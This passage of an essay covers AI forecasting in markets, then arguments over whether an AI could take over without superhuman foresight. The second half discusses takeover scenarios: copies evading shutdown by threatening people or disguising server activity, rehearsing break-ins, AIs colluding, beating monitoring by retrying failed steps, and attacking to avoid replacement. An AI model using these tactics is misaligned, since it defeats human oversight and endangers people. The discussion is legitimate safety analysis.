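According to CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025), the researchers retrained the model every year on the data available up to then, so it was not trained on the outcomes it had to predict. But they chose the method and the 170 variables with the benefit of decades of later research. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The statistician Leo Breiman published the modern version of that method only in 2001, so no manager could have used it in the early 1990s.

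The simulation also put one modern model into a market where nobody else had one. The model changed about half of each portfolio every quarter, and a large fund trading that much would have moved prices. It relied mostly on simple variables such as company size and trading volume, so some of the gains may have come from small companies whose shares are expensive to trade. Li and colleagues' strategies also did best on such shares. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, says that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the model.

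Even if the true gain was only a quarter as large, it would still have been larger than the managers' own, which would be good evidence that public information contained a lot that professional investors weren't using. According to deHaan, an investment firm could have found this information without AI by hiring enough analysts, but that would have cost too much. Grossman and Stiglitz's theory predicts this when research is expensive, which suggests that an agent that could do the research at little expense could learn more from the same documents.

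People seem to keep more of their advantage when documents contain only part of the relevant information. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst that beat most human analysts at forecasting share prices. Its lead was largest for complicated firms with a lot of public information. The humans remained competitive when the important facts were hard to judge without knowledge of the industry or firm, such as the value of a company's patents and brands.

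### What happened to hedge funds that used AI

A study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu shows how long an advantage lasts once people start using it, which simulations of the past can't do. They identified hedge funds that said they used AI to predict prices or generate trading signals, and compared them with other funds from 2005 to 2024. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarizes the study.

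Before 2017, the AI funds outperformed the others by about 0.5 percentage points a month, or roughly 6% a year. Since then, their advantage has been statistically indistinguishable from zero. Funds that adopted AI early lost their lead too, so experience with the technology didn't preserve it. *Hedge Fund Performance* (Bollen, Joenväärä and Kauppila) had already found a decline in the performance of hedge funds as a whole, but that can't explain why AI funds lost their lead over the others.

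Competition among the AI funds to exploit the same patterns seems unlikely to have eliminated their profits. Their returns had an average correlation of only 0.021 with one another, compared with 0.124 among other funds, and in 2024 they managed only about $12 billion. Firms that didn't advertise their use of AI may have been exploiting the same patterns, or the patterns themselves may have disappeared. Most of these funds also date from before language models became good forecasters, so their record doesn't show what the newest systems can do.

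Because the correlation is low, combining many AI traders could reduce the variability of returns. However many such funds an investor bought, her returns would vary at least as much as those of about eight independent funds if the correlation were 0.124, or about 48 if it were 0.021. Future AI traders may be more alike if they all rely on the same few language models.

### From $35 to $1.9 million

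A striking claim from 2026 concerns Kalshi, an American exchange for trading contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. Theo Summer, a cofounder of the forecasting company Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million there in seven months, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The Hindustan Times reports a total of $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Alexander heard the story from Summer himself. Nobody seems to have published an audit or a full list of the bets, and it is unclear how many of the decisions the AI made.

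If the figures are right, $35 grew 55,000-fold, which takes fewer than 16 doublings and doesn't prove extraordinary foresight. Kelly's gambler, betting at even odds with a wire that is right 64% of the time, would typically do it in about 275 bets, or little more than one a day. With a wire that is right 54% of the time, he would need about 3,400 bets, or 16 a day. Researching that many bets would exhaust a person, but software could keep up the pace. The result is therefore compatible with a forecaster that is only a little better than the market and works much faster than a human.

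Alexander asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by 100,000 again in the next seven months, which would have given him $200 billion. The founder said no, explaining that Kalshi has a limited amount of easy money, that his AI had already taken it, and that other people with similar systems had begun competing for what was left.

FutureSearch, another forecasting company, reports a more ordinary gain. According to the Hindustan Times, its AI made 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio between June and early September. The $6,000 profit is less than the company would pay an engineer for the same period, but 6% every three months would be an excellent return if it lasted. Alexander also writes that the company claims to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. He believes the claim but admits that the result could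 be luck.

Some people have made similar amounts. Edwin Dorsey made nearly $2 million on Kalshi in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Kalshi trader 'Kenobi' makes nearly $2 million, scores $928K from Nvidia bet* (2026). Almost half came from one bet that Jensen Huang would return to the chip company Nvidia. Mint's *Who is the mystery trader Kenobi?* describes how he studied photographs of a corporate meeting, followed an official's television interviews and read the exact wording of contracts. Earlier, he had hired an engineer to build software that tracked which words Donald Trump used and when. Another full-time trader said in KIOS's *They quit their day jobs to bet on current events* (2026) that he had made $100,000 in a month by working about 100 hours a week.

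A large profit doesn't always come from forecasting skill. The New Republic's *One "Lucky" Trader Hit Jackpot on Polymarket With Iran Bets* reports that an anonymous user of Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, made nearly $1 million by betting on military strikes and similar events with 93% accuracy. Such accuracy raises the obvious suspicion that the trader had inside information.

### The traders nobody hears about

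Reporters write about people who turn $35 into a fortune but seldom about those who lose it. Suppose a million people each bet $35 on a fair coin toss and kept betting everything they had. After 16 tosses, about 15 of them would have $2.3 million each and the rest would have nothing. Summer probably didn't make his profits this way, because seven months of trading presumably involved many smaller bets. But we would need a full record of his bets, including those from any accounts he abandoned, to tell how much of his profit was luck.

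Mint's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets* describes John Pederson, who turned about $2,000 into $41,000 on Kalshi, partly with a sports strategy he had developed with the help of AI. He then bet all of it on a celebrity saying a particular word on television, and lost. If he had stopped before that bet, his record could have been presented as a success story.

The same article reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 1.6 million Polymarket accounts, in which 0.1% of the accounts took 67% of the profits. Kalshi says that 2.9 of its users lose money for every one who makes any. Many of the winners are professionals who use automated systems and expensive data. Automated systems evidently do well in these markets, but many are fast trading programs that don't forecast wars or elections.

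A test is less open to this bias if researchers choose the systems before they know the results. *AI managed household portfolios* tracked share portfolios recommended by versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Over six months, the portfolios beat the S&P 500 index of large American companies by 1.7 percentage points. Compared with shares of similar companies, their advantage was only 0.6 points, which could easily have been chance. The models seem to have done well mostly because they favored kinds of shares that happened to rise. Preseen's bot did beat all the human entrants in Metaculus's Market Pulse contest, which is only about finance, but entrants didn't have to find anyone willing to take the other side of a bet.

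### What happens when everyone has a similar system

Suppose a Kalshi contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 50 cents, and the best estimate anyone could make of the event's probability is 60%. The first AI to work this out expects to make 10 cents on each contract it buys at 50 cents. Its purchases push the price to 58 cents. A second AI, just as accurate, then expects to make only 2 cents per contract, and fees may take all of that. The new price is also a much better estimate of the event's probability, and anyone can see it for free.

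The second AI forecasts as well as the first but makes almost nothing. Farboodi, Singal and colleagues stress in *Valuing Financial Data* that the value of information to one investor depends on what all the others know. In a prediction market, one side of every contract wins what the other side loses, so the average profit before fees is zero, however accurate the traders are. An AI can profit only from traders who forecast worse or react more slowly than it does.

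Trading profits are therefore a poor measure of how far people are from the limit of what anyone can foresee. AI traders might stop making money because they have reached that limit, but they would also stop if they had all become far better than the best human forecasters and were trading mostly against one another. Large profits are just as ambiguous, because Medallion made $100 billion with forecasts only slightly better than a coin toss. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every profit reported so far and still maintain that machines will never forecast elections much better than trained people.

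Competition also doesn't push every price all the way to the best estimate. A reader of Astral Codex Ten who works in high-frequency trading explained that fees, disputes over the wording of contracts and thin trading leave some prices imprecise. If the highest offer to buy a contract is 20 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 80, those offers give little indication of how likely the event is.

Prediction markets may reveal little about a superintelligence's foresight on long-range questions, where the two sides disagree most. Suppose a contract that pays $1 in five years if an event happens costs 60 cents, and a superintelligence knows that the true probability is 66%. Buying the contract would return 10% on average over the five years. If the exchange pays no interest, a savings account at 3% a year would return 16%, so the superintelligence would not buy the contract and its knowledge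 would not affect the price.

People who trade without AI systems will probably be the first to lose out. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other cofounder, told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts, and that AI systems will soon dominate the exchanges where ordinary people bet. One professional on Kalshi already adjusts his offers 30 times a second, according to Mint. Someone who offers to sell a contract at 50 cents and then steps away may return to find that news has raised its value to 70 cents and a machine has already bought it for 50.

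## Arguments about whether an AI could overpower people without foresight

Some writers argue that the limits on prediction make people less likely to lose control of a superintelligence. Taking control of the world away from people would require a long plan, they reason, and even a superintelligence couldn't foresee enough to make long plans much better than people do. Nobody can safely test this conclusion directly, so both sides argue mostly from imagined scenarios.

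### Two versions of the argument

Barak and Edelman assume that a single AI will one day far outperform today's humans in many fields, and that AIs with long-term goals can exist. They argue that people could still keep control because they will have AI tools too, including systems that do short tasks, such as writing code, and have no long-term goals. To overpower people equipped with these tools, a hostile AI would need a large extra advantage from long-term planning. Barak and Edelman think the world is too unpredictable for planning to provide one.

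Some argue that an AI takeover might involve setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. If an AI is not much better than humans at this kind of planning, people may be able to stop it the way they stop criminals and hostile states, through prevention and deterrence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay doesn't depend on how far ahead an AI plans. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but deny that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use it. They say this makes control "much more tractable". People could audit AI systems before using them, monitor them, limit each system's access to what its task requires, and install circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They exclude military AI from their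 analysis.

If companies run entirely by AI kept beating companies with human leaders and AI advisers over many years, that would be strong evidence against Barak and Edelman's version of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's version would be seriously weakened if people could no longer improve on an AI's work in fields such as security and strategy, as has already happened in chess.

Olivia S., in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is nearly true by definition, because any improvement in AI also improves the combination of a person and an AI, even if the person contributes nothing. The comparison is still useful, because it matters whether AIs that people control could hold back a hostile one.

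The argument assumes that those machines are on the people's side. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Alexander co-wrote, describes a scenario in which they aren't. China and the United States each rely on a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from its owners', for defense against the other, and the two AIs make a deal. The essay grants that people might still be able to defend themselves if only some AIs were misaligned. Both versions of the argument therefore require powerful AIs that people can trust, and limits on forecasting don't make AIs trustworthy.

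### Are people's limits real limits?

Like Sotala, the AI Futures Project accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that people have reached them. It argues that the best performer in a village usually loses to the best in a city, who usually loses to the best in the world. It adds that people in the past would have set the limit on forecasting too low, at professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without software in 2020.

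One reader replied that athletes also keep breaking records, but by smaller and smaller margins. So past improvement is compatible with a limit just above the current record. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that the limits to forecasting could be anywhere, including "exactly where we are now". Its argument shows that Narayanan and Kapoor haven't established their claim, but not that there is much room for improvement.

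Olivia S. adds the example of predicting protein shapes, where she says people's accuracy had leveled off at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The scientists already used computers, so even people with software were far below the accuracy that was possible. But a protein's chemical sequence largely determines its shape, and AlphaFold learned from a large archive of shapes that laboratories had measured. Neither advantage exists for elections or wars. The example is therefore weak evidence about noisy fields, but good evidence that an AI could far surpass people in technology, which might matter more in a struggle for power.

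### Numbers and speed

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity. He supposes that around 2036 a company develops an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so on the estimates he uses, the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

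People could try to switch these computers off, so the copies would first need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests they might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing their usual work. They could then develop weapons or break into other computers. Human conspirators do similar things without being able to forecast the distant future.

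Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it. His argument is about what such a population might achieve, not how likely it is to exist. The assumption of cooperation is especially important, because 300 million copies that reported one another's plots would be much less dangerous. His scenario would be less plausible if experiments showed that large groups of AI agents achieved little more than small groups, or could not keep a secret from human monitors.

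The economist Noah Smith makes a related argument about productivity on his blog Noahpinion (2026). He discusses the AI researcher François Chollet's suggestion that increasing intelligence is like making a ball rounder, with each improvement mattering less than the last. Smith replies that AI could still transform the economy, because people can keep building more of it and it can handle far more data than a person.

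One of Smith's examples is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. Nobody can write down how Zeiss does it, because the skill consists of many small techniques known to different employees. He thinks an AI with sensors throughout a factory could learn such techniques and suggest many small experiments. The same method could improve a weapons factory, and the AI would only have to predict how each experiment would affect the next batch, but it would need to have a factory first.

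Speed could be another advantage. Suppose an AI works 100 times as fast as a person, and officials need three days to agree on a response to a break-in. The AI can do 300 days of human work before they act. Automated defenses would reduce this advantage, and speed helps much less when the next step is to build a power station or wait for a shipment.

### Technical skill

Barak and Edelman expect AI to become better at hacking than people are today. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, so hacking is a short-term task in their sense. If an AI could gain enough power by hacking alone, it wouldn't need to be good at long-term planning.

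They reply that defenders would also have AI, and could use it to prove mathematically that much more software is secure. Suppose, for example, that a network has 1,000 programs, and each has a 99.9% chance of containing no flaw that an attacker could use. If the flaws are independent, the whole network has only a 37% chance of being secure. If better proofs raise each program's chance to 99.999%, the network's chance rises to 99%.

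The result depends on how thoroughly defenders use their AI, and on whether attackers can get around the software, for example by tricking an employee into revealing a password. Neither side needs to forecast much. Researchers could test Barak and Edelman's reply by having AI defenders protect a realistic network against more capable AI attackers.

### Plans that can survive surprises

Byrnes replied to Heninger and Johnson that a capable agent would choose plans that don't rely on unpredictable events, and this also applies to takeovers. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly behave well and wait. He compares them to a population that doesn't attack its government until it can unite and has a real chance of winning. The rebels don't have to foresee when that chance will come, as long as they recognize it when it does.

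An agent that can recover from mistakes also has much better odds than Barak and Edelman's calculation about long plans implies, because that calculation treats every dead end as final. Suppose an AI's plan has ten steps. It can retry a step that fails, unless the failure exposes the plan and people shut the AI down. If each try succeeds with probability p, and each failure exposes the plan with probability d, the AI's chance of getting through a step is

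p / (p + (1 − p)d).

The table shows its chance of completing all ten steps.

| Chance that a failure exposes the plan | Each try works 80% of the time | Each try works 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% | 95% |
| 50% | 31% | 77% |
| 100% | 11% | 60% |

With no monitoring, the AI eventually succeeds however often it fails. Monitoring that catches half of its failures cuts the less skilled AI's chance of success to 31%, but the more skilled AI still succeeds 77% of the time. The reduction supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on monitoring, though not for the reason they give. People are safer here because they can detect mistakes, and they would be just as safe if the future were easy to predict.

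Even a skilled agent often fails the first time it tries something new. SpaceX's engineers understood the physics, but the first three launches of their Falcon 1 rocket each failed for a different reason before the fourth reached orbit in 2008. An AI whose first open attack failed might not get another chance.

However, an AI could rehearse parts of a takeover. It could practise break-ins on copies of the software, and people would pay it to run factories and manage supplies, which would give it practice at both. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of spreading AI through the economy, perhaps including the armed forces, because it is profitable. The AI might then need to keep only a short part of its plan secret, though it would have had the least practice at that part.

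Simulations with unexpected setbacks are one way to test whether AIs can carry out such plans. The agent that gave up on its online shop on day 104 did very badly. If later agents kept failing in similar ways, a takeover that relied on correcting mistakes would look less plausible.

### Making the world easier to predict

An agent can also change its surroundings so that it has less to predict. AI Impacts notes that city planners try to prevent traffic from becoming chaotic. An employer can predict that a worker will arrive at nine, because he pays her to, even though he can't predict her thoughts. An AI that already had money, property or weapons could use contracts, rules and threats to make people's behavior more predictable.

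A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that defenders who watch closely and react quickly can undo a cleverer agent's interference with much less intelligence than the agent needed to plan it. Defenders can also act at random to be unpredictable, as in matching pennies. If a guard rolls dice to decide when to patrol, the agent would have to disable him or keep an accomplice in the building who could respond to whatever he did.

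Another commenter thought that people can usually restrain one another only because they are of similar intelligence. He imagined a ruthless genius in sole charge of a hospital ward, where the much less intelligent patients could not stop him. But this man already controls access to the ward, so the example shows what a more intelligent agent might do with control and gives little evidence about how it would get it. Researchers could test this in a simulated network by giving a less capable defender better access and faster feedback than a more capable attacker, and observing which of them ended up in control.

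### Opponents face the same noise

An AI could win a war without predicting it well, as long as it fights better than its opponents, who can't predict it well either. Small advantages can add up over many decisions about supplies, repairs and troop movements.

Noise can help the weaker side when a few large events decide the result. This gives people a better chance against a stronger AI, but even if the outcome were as random as a coin toss, humanity would have a 50% chance of losing. People would also have to win every such conflict. If AIs made 100 independent attempts to take over, each with a 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. People would probably learn from the failures, so later attempts should be harder.

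### When uncertainty deters an AI

An AI may decide not to attempt a takeover if it is unsure of the outcome. Suppose it would get everything it wants from a successful takeover, nothing from a failed one, and 60% of what it wants by continuing to work with people. It should attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. In an unpredictable world, it may never be that confident.

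How much the risk of failure deters an AI from attacking depends on what it stands to lose. If it expects people to replace it next month and would otherwise get only 5% of what it wants, an attack with a 10% chance of success is worth attempting. People could therefore discourage an attack by giving AIs something valuable to lose, as well as by improving their own defenses.

The AI also has to judge its chances correctly. Suppose 100 separately developed AIs each have a 10% chance of success and would attack if they thought the chance was above 50%. If their estimates are typically off by about 20 percentage points, roughly two of them will be overconfident enough to attack. Two independent attempts would have a 19% chance of at least one success, and even failed attempts could kill many people. A superintelligence should be better calibrated than this, so rash attacks are more likely to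 come from less capable systems.

Failed attacks would give people a warning. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but in his scenario scattered incidents don't lead the world to stop using AI. He also points out that revolutions can turn from quiet discontent into open fighting very quickly.

### Which disasters would require superhuman foresight

Limits on prediction rule out some catastrophic scenarios and hardly affect others.

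| Scenario | Does the AI need more foresight than people have? | What would count against the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| One remark by an AI sets off a long chain of foreseen events that kills everyone | Yes, more than any agent could have | Chaos theory already does |
| An AI gains power through companies and elections over ten years of secret planning | Probably some, but less if it can correct its course | AI-run organizations do no better over many years than people with AI advisers |
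| Millions of human-level AIs seize computers and weapons | No | AIs can't cooperate without people finding out |
| An AI takes over vital computer systems before people can respond | No | AI defenders hold off more capable AI attackers |
| Somebody uses AI to engineer a deadly pathogen | No | AI gives attackers little practical help, or defenses improve faster |
| People hand over decisions until they can't take them back | No | Institutions regularly take decisions back from AI when they want to |

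Olivia S. considers engineered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI would only have to reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Barak and Edelman accept that such misuse is a real danger but leave it out of their argument. An attacker who only wants to destroy has less to predict than one who wants to rule afterwards.

The gradual handover is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in charge, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that cautious institutions often can't stop them. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help make clinical decisions, while the prediction tools that hospitals officially adopted had made much less progress.

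A doctor who asks for advice can still reject it, so the figure doesn't show that doctors have handed over their decisions. But if the advice is usually right, doctors will have less and less reason to reject it, and may eventually lose the ability to tell when they should. The same could happen to managers and generals. An AI could gain a great deal of power this way if it accurately predicted next week's orders and next month's staffing needs, even if it could predict the next ten years no better than anyone else.
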